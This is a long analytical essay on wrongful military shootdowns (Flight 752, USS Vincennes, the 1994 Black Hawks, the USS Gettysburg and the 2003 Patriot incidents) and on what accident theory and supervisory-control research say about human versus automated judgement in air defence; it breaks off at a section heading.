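Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 left Tehran on the morning of 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq. Iranian air defences were expecting retaliation. In its final report of 2021, Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau traced the shootdown to a missile unit whose crew had moved it and failed to realign it properly, which left its bearings off by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the international airport therefore seemed to be flying towards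 Tehran from the southwest. The operator reported the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He was forbidden to fire without approval, but he fired anyway, and again about 30 seconds later. All 176 people on board died. The account of what happened inside the unit relies heavily on Iran's own report, which Canada and Ukraine, who both lost citizens, rejected as incomplete.

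Military crews also misidentify friendly aircraft that carry equipment to identify themselves. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024, and three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. All the airmen survived. NDTV, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot mistakenly fired three missiles at the F-15Es while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. A drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF transponders switched on. A former US fighter pilot quoted in the NDTV article found the incident "perplexing", because an F-15E looks little like an Iranian aircraft and flying without a transponder is not a reason to shoot.

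It is still not publicly clear who was responsible for the Kuwait losses. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, attributes them to Kuwaiti air defences and does not mention a fighter pilot. No inquiry seems to have published findings that settle the matter.

The inquiry into the loss of a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 has just begun. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes US Central Command's preliminary assessment that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after a series of Iranian drone and missile threats. The Pentagon has decided to replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The pilot is in good condition. A US official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet, but it is unclear whether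 they hit it. Iran's military says that another F-16 fired, according to Arab News' *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*. Central Command's statement doesn't specify what kind of aircraft was involved or whether a person or equipment made the identification, so the case can't yet count for or against human judgement.

### Expectation, stress and fatigue

Crews in most of these cases expected an attack. US intelligence had warned the ships in the Gulf about the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Expecting an attack is reasonable in itself, because an aircraft is more likely to be hostile during a battle.

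The mistake is to let the expectation change the reading as well. Suppose a crew gives even odds that a contact is a fighter on an attack run, and a climb is four times as likely from an airliner as from an attacker. When the contact climbs, the odds of an attack should drop to 1:4, or a 20% chance. But if someone who expects an attack misreads the climb as a descent, which is four times as likely from an attacker, the odds rise to 4:1, or 80%. If three colleagues repeat the misreading and the captain treats each report as a separate observation, the odds reach 256:1. He could weigh each report correctly on its own and still be almost certain of something false.

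Petrov relied on expectations too. He expected a new system to give false alarms and a real attack to be much larger. Chatham House describes his "gut feeling" as intuition guided by experience with patchy warning systems. But he kept his expectations separate from the data. He accepted that the screen showed five launches but doubted that they had happened, whereas the coordinator on the Vincennes reported a descent that his instruments did not show. Petrov was also lucky in what he expected. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* makes a similar point about 1979, when low tension between the superpowers made officers sceptical from the start. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same officers might have been jumpier in a crisis, or if the Soviets had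 happened to be testing missiles at the time.

Stress makes people concentrate on one task and look for confirmation of what they already think, because checking takes attention they don't have. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes Fogarty's conclusion that "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". During those seven minutes, the Vincennes had a jammed gun and made a turn at 30 knots that heeled the ship sharply, while its crew tracked an Iranian patrol plane that could have been guiding an attacker. Petrov was also under stress and remembered sitting frozen while the siren howled, but no rule limited how long he could think, and no aircraft was closing on his bunker.

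The effects of fatigue are harder to trace. In an experiment Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid published in 1997, people who had been awake for 17 hours did about as badly at a hand-eye coordination task as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. Tiredness may have affected the missile crew in Tehran, who fired soon after six in the morning at the end of a night on alert. But the misalignment and the lost message explain more of what happened there, and in June 1980 officers caught the false alarm even though it came in the middle of the night.

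### Would a machine without fear make fewer mistakes?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots might behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not faultlessly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, from 2010, he pointed out that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target and accept the risk of being hit. It does not get frightened or angry, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person. Arkin also thought software could avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress bend new information to fit a story they already believe. His example was the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians.

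Flight 752 probably supports Arkin's argument better than the other accidents do. A launcher that stayed locked until the coordination centre approved a shot would not have fired, however frightened its operator was. But such a lock needs no artificial intelligence, and it would have moved the decision to another person rather than to a machine. A fully automatic launcher would have received the same false bearing as the operator.

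The Vincennes case supports Arkin's argument less than it seems to. Software would surely have read the altitude correctly. But if Crowe was right that the altitude hardly mattered, a machine unaffected by stress but given the same orders would still have fired on an unidentified aircraft that kept coming and didn't answer. It also couldn't have held fire at the risk of being hit, because it would have been defending a ship full of sailors. Arkin's point about self-sacrifice holds for unmanned weapons, and a drone pilot a thousand miles from the fighting gets much of the same benefit.

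Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, replied that a machine's lack of fear does not enable it to tell a civilian from a fighter. His objection is weaker now that software can check a contact against flight schedules and monitor civilian radio, but Maven's trouble with snow and unfamiliar terrain shows that it still partly holds. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch argued that soldiers feel compassion as well as fear, and that compassion sometimes stops them from killing people whom their orders would let them kill. Arkin's survey suggests that it often doesn't, but a machine would need some other restraint.

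Removing the operator's fear does not remove the fear of whoever sets the firing threshold. A commander who has just lost a ship may set it at 10% for every launcher in the fleet. Software errors also tend to repeat, because a flaw in a classifier affects every unit that runs it, whereas a coordinator who misreads a number affects one ship. Automated functions can fail without fear being involved, as in 2003, when Patriot's contributed to the deaths of friendly aircrew.

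### What accident counts leave out

Counting wrongful shootdowns by people and by machines doesn't show which is more likely to err, because the count omits how many harmless aircraft each encountered. Suppose crews have met 10,000 harmless aircraft and shot down two, while automatic systems have met 500 and shot down one. The machines have half as many accidents but ten times the error rate, at 0.2% against 0.02%. Nobody can calculate such rates for real forces, because wrongful shootdowns lead to inquiries but correct decisions to hold fire usually leave no record. The judgement made aboard the Sides is public only because another ship fired at the same aircraft. The Fogarty inquiry also mentions that USS Halsey had warned away an Iranian F-14 the day before, an event that would otherwise have drawn little attention.

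Warning centres have kept poor records too. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 NORAD did not record false data caused by its own computers and communications equipment, and its spokesmen could only estimate that this happened two or three times a year. Even with a complete log, someone would have to establish afterwards what each spared contact had been. The log would also have to include cases like the Stark, where holding fire was the mistake.

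A record with no errors is weak evidence that a system is safe unless the record is long. If a system has met n harmless aircraft and fired on none, one can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 such encounters, the true rate could still be as high as one in a hundred. Forces also tend to use automatic fire where there are few civilians, so an automatic system may look safer than a crew working under a busy air corridor.

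Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. About thirty centres received it. One obeyed, and the others recognised it as an error, but the order came in peacetime, when they had little reason to believe it.

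## How large, closely linked systems fail

A false order reached about thirty Soviet command centres because one automatic network served them all. Such networks let armed forces react quickly, but they also spread faults. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems the connections make serious accidents inevitable, however careful the staff are.

### Normal accidents

Perrow's starting case was Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where more than half of a reactor's core melted in March 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of his theory, he traces the accident to four failures. Pumps that fed the cooling system stopped. Someone had left valves closed, which blocked the backup supply. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck, so cooling water escaped. A newly installed control-room indicator light went out when the relief valve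 received the signal to close, although the valve had not closed. Three of these failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone.

Together, the failures baffled the reactor's operators. A stuck valve made the water level rise in one vessel while the core was losing water. The operators were trained never to let that vessel fill up, so they cut back the emergency water supply, which made the accident worse. About two hours later, someone who had just arrived worked out what was happening. Without him, the whole core might have melted.

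Perrow's theory rests on two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part soon affects the others and there is little slack for stopping, waiting or finding a substitute. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a department can find another lecturer if one falls ill. Nuclear plants have both properties, and Perrow puts weapon systems in the same class. He called accidents in such systems normal, meaning that they are an inescapable part of the system, though they may be rare.

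A similar valve failure had already occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there also cut back the emergency water, but their reactor was running at only 9% of capacity and they found the fault in time. According to Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactors at both plants, then wrote a memo suggesting that the company warn its other customers. The memo went round the company for months. When a colleague finally met the manager who was supposed to deal with it, at a water cooler, the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off, and the colleague could not tell which problem he meant.

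Perrow thought these people had done their jobs. American plants sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events every year, and people could identify the few that mattered only in hindsight. Linking all the plants and laboratories more tightly would have given everyone more signals than they could handle. But warnings are less likely to get through when links are loose. For example, outdated coordinates reportedly went uncorrected until the strike on the school in Minab because databases were not connected.

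Perrow saw a similar dilemma over who should be in charge. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. If the system is also complex, it needs local control too, because only the operators are close enough to make sense of small, odd failures. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both, and concluded that society should abandon or drastically redesign some of its most dangerous systems.

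The theory is hard to test. Perrow accepts that most accidents, including Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, have ordinary causes, such as a broken part or a bad decision. That leaves few disasters for the theory to explain. And if a complex, tightly coupled system has run safely for decades, he can always reply that an accident hasn't happened yet.

### Organisations with few accidents

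Other researchers asked why some dangerous organisations have so few accidents. They studied two US aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and called them high-reliability organisations. One of these researchers, Karlene Roberts, proposed that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and didn't. The researchers said such organisations made safety a goal alongside performance, rehearsed emergencies, studied their near misses and had several people check anything important. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

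Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise this research on several grounds. They argue that almost any organisation passes Roberts's test, since one can imagine a catastrophe at any moment of its work. The researchers they criticise also observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather and the main aim was to get everyone down safely. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately reduced its coupling, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart, and the safety of such simple, loosely coupled systems supports Perrow's theory.

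The point about peacetime matters most for armed forces. In May 2025, during combat operations in the Red Sea, the carrier USS Harry S. Truman lost a jet when the gear that catches landing aircraft failed. The reliability researchers had admired how crews set this gear, because at least three people control the setting. But sailors had reassembled the gear wrongly that morning, and the man who should have inspected it probably didn't look, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Investigators thought tiredness had led the crew to take shortcuts.

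Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found near misses, although decades without an accidental nuclear war had seemed to support the reliability researchers. In one near miss, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired incorrectly, so pilots heard the signal to take off in their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

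In this case, a safety device, the sabotage alarm, nearly caused the launch of nuclear weapons. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better, and he added reasons of his own. As Perrow summarises them, people have limited time and attention, and groups within the military protect their own interests, so they often failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons.

Sagan's evidence weakens the claim that good organisations can be relied on, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe was inevitable. Somebody stopped the planes at Volk Field, which a reliability researcher could count as a success. Nobody knows how many near misses to expect under each theory.

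### Safety as a control loop

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who co-wrote the 2011 critique, accepts Perrow's diagnosis but not his pessimism. Dulac and colleagues think he was pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, redundancy, meaning spare parts and extra checks. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. They don't need to foresee every accident, because some protections, such as lifeboats, help whatever the cause.

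Leveson also rejects the assumption that accidents start with something breaking. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded. The programmers had been told that such a signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the combination was unsafe.

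Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, uses a model of the process it controls to choose an action. The action changes the process, and feedback updates the model. For a missile crew, the process is the airspace around it, and the model is the crew's belief about which contacts are hostile. The actions include firing and holding fire, and the feedback comes from radar, IFF and radio. Accidents happen when the model doesn't match the process. Control loops are also layered, so the captain controls the crew, the admiral controls the captain, and each has a separate model and separate feedback.

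An action, or the lack of one, can be unsafe in four ways. Earlier accidents supply an example of each.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taking an action that safety requires | USS Stark holds its fire and two Iraqi missiles hit it |
| Taking an action that creates a danger | USS Vincennes fires on an airliner |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator near Tehran fires on flight 752 before getting approval |
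| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The Vincennes operator leaves the IFF query pointing at Bandar Abbas after the airliner has left |

The list is most useful before an accident. For each command a crew can give, designers can go through the four kinds of mistake and ask what false picture of the situation would lead a sensible person to make each one. The list proves less as an explanation afterward, because one can describe almost any accident as a false picture or missing feedback. It also gives no probabilities, so a navy cannot use it to estimate how often to expect a shootdown.

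### The Black Hawks and practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The sky was clear, and a US AWACS radar plane was there to track aircraft in the area. The helicopters were carrying officials from the same operation that the fighters were protecting.

The written rules required fighters to search the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered it. The helicopter crews had worked in the area for about three years and often went in earlier. The rest of the operation had come to treat them as an exception, but the fighter pilots still expected to be first. The helicopters were on a different radio frequency and were using an IFF code meant for outside the zone. The AWACS crew had tracked the helicopters as friendly earlier that morning but did not warn the pilots. The pilots flew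 past at high speed to identify the helicopters and mistook the Black Hawks for Soviet-made Hinds, which Iraq flew.

Scott Snook, an army officer who studied organisations, called the underlying process practical drift in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). People write procedures for the moments when everyone must coordinate closely. Most days require less coordination, so each group adjusts the rules to suit its own work, usually for good reasons, but assumes that the others still follow the written version. These differences cause no accident until an unusual day brings the groups together and each acts on mistaken assumptions about the others. According to Perrow, the operation had flown more than 1,000 sorties before one went wrong, which is why nobody had noticed the drift.

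Stricter enforcement would not clearly solve the problem. Dulac and colleagues cite studies in which nuclear plant operators regularly modified their instructions, and did so sensibly given their workload. Operators at Three Mile Island followed their training and made the accident worse. Managers praise operators for breaking a rule when doing so prevents an accident, but punish them for being unreliable when it causes one. It may be better to find out how people really work and make sure that the other groups know.

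Outsiders could not fully examine how the Air Force had assigned responsibility. When GAO, which investigates for Congress, reviewed the Air Force's inquiry, the Department of Defense stopped it from interviewing key officials. The department argued that questions from Congress would compromise the independence of military justice.

### Why more checks can disappoint

The usual reaction to an accident is to add a check. If a check misses 1 error in 10, and three such checks are independent, all three miss the same error with probability

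0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 time in 1,000. But suppose that all three read the same source, and that each misses an error only because the source is faulty. Then they fail together, 1 time in 10, and the two extra checks add nothing except confidence.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose each check still fails 10% of the time, including the 2% of the time when a shared fault defeats all three, and the other failures are independent. All three checks then fail together about 2.05% of the time, twenty times as often as the simple calculation suggests. Adding a fourth check of the same kind lowers this only to 2.00%. Halving the rate of the shared fault, while each check still fails 10% of the time, lowers it to about 1.1%. In that situation, money spent on a separate source of data prevents far more failures than money spent on another person to look at the same screen.

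A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes several parts of a system fail. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off each one. People can also fail together, as three men on the Vincennes may have done when they repeated a colleague's false report.

Checkers may also take less care when there are more of them, because they expect the others to catch any errors they miss themselves. If three people each independently miss half of all errors, together they miss 1 in 8. One careful person who misses 1 in 10 would do better. Sagan has argued, on similar grounds, that redundancy can do more harm than good. This is a reason for forces to ask what each check depends on and who knows when it has stopped working, but not a reason to remove their checks.

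### How the Gettysburg shot down its own side's jet

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was guarding the aircraft carrier Truman in the Red Sea. The Truman's jets had just attacked the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. As the jets came back to land, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at them. The crew of an F/A-18 ejected just before one missile destroyed the jet. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet.

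The Navy released a heavily censored investigation in December 2025. According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the causes included too little training together and too little "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. The details journalists found in the investigation fit Leveson's loop well.

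The Gettysburg's captain was the controller, and he had a poor picture of the airspace before anyone fired. His ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group (the carrier and the ships and aircraft that operate with it). The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships cut the group's planned training at sea from ten days to two. The cruiser also took no part in planning the night's strikes, although it was in charge of the group's air defence. Many of its watch team did not know when the jets would leave or how they would return.

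The feedback to the crew was worse. Marine Corps Times reports that Link 16, a radio network over which ships and aircraft automatically share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and went down for about three hours on the evening of the strike. The ship's IFF (identification friend or foe) system had failed repeatedly. While the jets were returning, the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser. The radar on the group's early-warning plane was also having problems.

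After the watch changed, the incoming team did not know the IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025), so a jet that didn't answer an IFF query looked to them like something that couldn't answer. They also believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They tagged the two jets "unknown", then took them for cruise missiles. An aircraft approaching a carrier to land flies towards it, as an anti-ship missile does.

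Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, suggests in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that several checks failed because they shared one program. By his account, IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic-warfare reports all passed through it, and messages of all three types were getting stuck. Before any launch the ship automatically queries the target, and its missile will not fire if a correct encrypted IFF reply comes back. This lock works only when a reply gets through. Designers can't make the ship hold fire whenever no reply arrives, because a real incoming missile never replies either. One operator had recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but he reported this by pressing a button rather than speaking, and his report got stuck as well.

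Eyer wrote in February 2025, before the Navy released its findings, and relied on unnamed sources. Later evidence supports part of his account. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a Navy officer saying the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has since paid for repairs and retraining. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed is hard to reconcile with this, unless "mechanical" excludes software and electronics. Eyer's claim that the Navy knew of serious faults in the program and didn't tell the ship's crew still lacks public confirmation.

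The admiral's staff on the carrier supervised the captain under what the Navy calls command by negation. The captain may fire without asking, and the admiral or his battle watch captain can overrule him. This is a practical answer to Perrow's dilemma because it leaves fast decisions with the ship and the veto with the people who see more. But if the staff say nothing, the captain's decision stands. At 11:25 p.m. Zulu time (GMT), the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the display had shown as an enemy missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

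That silence fits the first row of Leveson's table, but an immediate order would probably not have saved the jet that was hit. Both missiles were launched between 11:25 and 11:26. An order within seconds might have prevented the second launch, and investigators said that the admiral should have stopped it. The order still mattered after both launches because the Gettysburg was also tracking a third friendly jet.

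Enough information to prevent the accident existed, but it was scattered. Eyer says that at least one person on the carrier announced over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard. Software that followed the radio circuits and compared each track with the carrier's list of returning aircraft could probably have combined this information, and current AI models are well suited to such work. The software would have needed its own access to the data, because relying on the program in which Eyer says messages were getting stuck would have given it the same blind spot.

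### What the captain could have known

Investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. In the 1990s, the engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as noticing what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The Gettysburg's crew noticed the jets but misunderstood what they were seeing, and then wrongly predicted a missile strike.

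The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel complained in 2004 that "loss of situation awareness", when used to explain an accident, can be little more than another way of saying that someone was wrong. The term means more when researchers measure situation awareness beforehand, as Endsley did by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking operators what was happening. A test like that on the Gettysburg, with a broken IFF, might have revealed the problem before the deployment.

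He could have found out about some of the problems, because they were known on board. Several members of the watch team told investigators that the IFF had frequent faults, and Link 16 had been down that evening. He also knew that his ship had missed the planning. He had been surprised when commanders moved more of the strike jets to air defence that night, and had called his superiors to say he was concerned. But he could not have seen a report that was stuck in a computer or, if Eyer is right, known about software faults that nobody had disclosed.

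An example with invented numbers shows how much the IFF fault mattered. Suppose that of every five contacts approaching the carrier at that moment, one is a missile and four are returning jets. If the IFF works, a jet fails to reply only 1 time in 100, while a missile never replies. A contact that doesn't reply then has a 96% chance of being a missile. If the IFF fails half the time, that chance falls to 33%. The new watch team may have acted as if the chance were 96% when it was 33%.

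But correcting that one belief would not have been enough, because the team also thought every jet had landed. Someone who starts out 99% sure a contact is a missile will stay about that sure whether or not the IFF works. Either mistake alone could have produced near-certainty. This is the kind of bad luck Perrow describes, although both mistakes had causes that somebody could have dealt with.

Even 33% might have justified firing if there had been no time to check, since a missile that hit the carrier could have killed far more people than the two in the jet. But a lower figure would have given the captain a reason to check. Investigators found that watch teams across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose. The public version leaves out much of the evidence for this, so it's unclear how many seconds the captain himself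 had. Investigators also had months to assemble facts that he would have had to pick out in a noisy room during an attack.

His clearest mistake may therefore have come before the launch. A captain who knows his IFF is unreliable can require a second source before firing on anything coming from the direction of his own jets, and can make every new watch team repeat the list of broken equipment aloud. Investigators thought he could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and the crew's weaknesses. This seems fair for the faults people on board had noticed.

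### Blaming him and blaming the system

Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." The Navy's investigators blamed both. They found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that they found fault up and down the chain of command, including too much trust in what the ship's technology displayed, but blamed the captain most.

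These findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Whether the captain deserves blame depends on what he knew, what he could reasonably have checked and what his job required of him, while the chance of another such accident depends on what other captains will face. One way to judge that chance is to imagine competent replacements with the same ship, crew and information. If most of them would also have fired, punishing this captain does little for safety. If most would have asked the carrier, his own judgement made a difference, and the Navy needs to look at how it selects and trains captains. The investigators evidently believed that a prudent captain would have held fire, though they didn't test other captains in the same situation.

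Perrow reserves the term "pure system accident" for cases where nobody did anything seriously wrong. This accident does not qualify, because the strike group had left faults largely unaddressed for weeks. The group also lacked two things the reliability researchers recommend: practice together and people who speak up. The Navy had still certified it as ready to deploy, partly because, according to Eyer, the Navy has too few cruisers and carriers to hold a weak ship back.

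In practice, blaming people interferes with learning from failures. Perrow observes that investigators usually blame operators first, because replacing an operator is cheaper than redesigning a system. Babcock & Wilcox, for example, blamed the operators at Three Mile Island. Eyer recalls that in the 2000s staff at the Navy's surface force headquarters spoke of "the sacrificial captain", whose removal spared everyone else awkward questions. People who expect punishment also have a reason to keep quiet about small errors, which higher loops need as feedback.

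The Navy tried to collect safety lessons separately from its other inquiries. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Navy's vice chief announced three inquiries soon after the shootdown: one into the incident, one into the strike group, and one by the Naval Safety Center to collect safety lessons. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, also accepted part of the blame in writing, saying he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group from worn equipment and limited practice.

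Accounts differ on why the captain left his post in January 2025. The War Zone and Marine Corps Times say the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he had finished a standard two-year tour. The Navy says it took action against all the operators involved but has not published what it did. Accounts of the ejection also leaked onto social media. Investigators said this happened because the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be fixing the problem or answering for it.

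## Supervising an automated air defence system

A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless someone stops it, whereas the Gettysburg's captain had to decide to fire. Patriots shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the inquiries that followed are some of the best public evidence on what happens when a machine does the task and people supervise it.

### From operating to supervising

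Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed the idea of supervisory control while thinking about spacecraft. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) explains that a radio signal can take minutes or hours to reach a distant craft, so nobody on the ground can steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed that the craft's computer handle the details while people set its goals and step in when necessary. A missile crew has a similar problem, because an incoming missile leaves too little time for people to work through every step of an engagement.

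Sheridan listed five jobs that remain for the supervisor: planning, teaching the computer (giving it instructions and settings), monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. The Patriot crews of 2003 mostly monitored and intervened. Other people had programmed the criteria the computer used to identify missiles, and nobody had shown the crews where those criteria failed.

He also ranked automation on a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. Patriot's two modes are levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects within a limited time.

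In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that one number can't describe how automated a whole system is, because designers can automate each stage of a task to a different degree. They distinguished four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The table applies these stages to Patriot, using the description of its modes in John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

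| Stage | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radar detects and tracks objects | Same |
| Analysing it | Software classifies each track, and the crew adds what it knows from elsewhere | Same |
| Choosing an action | The system fires only if the operator approves | The system fires unless the operator stops it |
| Carrying it out | The missile steers itself to the target, and the operator can abort it in flight | Same |

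Switching modes changes only the step in the third row of the table. Both 2003 shootdowns began at the step in the second row, when the software reported a missile that did not exist.

Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to consider how reliable the automation is, the consequences of a failure, and how the automation affects the operator's workload, awareness, trust and skill. They accepted that keeping a person active might make a system perform worse than full automation could in theory. Broadly, they favoured heavy automation of the first two stages where it is reliable, and more caution about the third where mistakes would be serious. But caution in the third stage achieves little if the operator can rely only on the software's own analysis.

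### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the supervisor's difficulty in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a task because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave operators the parts they couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators also lose the practice they need for those parts. Controlling a process by hand teaches them how it responds and gives them a feel for what will happen next, but a supervisor who has only watched it for months must take over without that experience, when the process is already behaving strangely.

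If designers gave a decision to a computer because it can weigh more data faster than a person, the operator can't check that decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Invented numbers can illustrate how far her argument holds. Suppose a crew handles 500 alarms a year. If the software mislabels 1 in 50, the crew sees ten errors a year and learns what they look like. If it mislabels 1 in 5,000, the crew sees one error every ten years, which is longer than most soldiers stay in the job. If the first crew catches 60% of the errors and the second only 10%, the first misses an error in 0.8% of alarms and the second in 0.018%. The rate of missed errors is still about 44 times lower with the better software,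 even though its operators are nearly useless as a check.

So Bainbridge's argument is a poor reason to reject good automation, but a strong reason to test whether operators can do the job before counting them as a safeguard. The worst position is probably what Hawley calls the "dangerous middle ground", where a system is too unreliable to be left alone but works well enough that its operators get little practice at intervening. Simulators help, though he notes that the extreme situations in which a system most needs a skilled person are also the hardest to train for.

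### Attention on a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and responding whenever it took a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Hawley and colleagues cite later research that similarly found that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but operators can fill it in without thinking about what they are writing.

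Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals late in the session, so their performance did not collapse after half an hour. But missile crews see signals much less often and keep longer watches. After the Iraq shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air defence school, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

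The crews in 2003 noticed the tracks and reacted quickly, so fading attention doesn't explain much of what happened. They struggled in the minute of panic, when they had to identify a track without having followed the aircraft around it. Psychologists call this being out of the loop, and more alertness alone would not have fixed it.

### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are much easier to confuse with one another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles come too fast for people to handle each step.

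The Army returned pleased with the results. According to Hawley, it then cut training and put less experienced people in its crews. He wrote a paper in 1992 that warned against relying on automatic mode, and says his arguments had no effect. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had also shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach operator training.

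Two people in a van ran the engagement in each Patriot battery. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at MIT, describes a tactical control officer who identified the target and decided whether to engage, and an assistant who fired. Bertuccelli allowed about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the officer to verify the track, and another 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load the data. An Iraqi Al Samoud missile spent three or four minutes in the air. He also found that the crews' simulators did not train them to deal with false targets.

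### The Tornado

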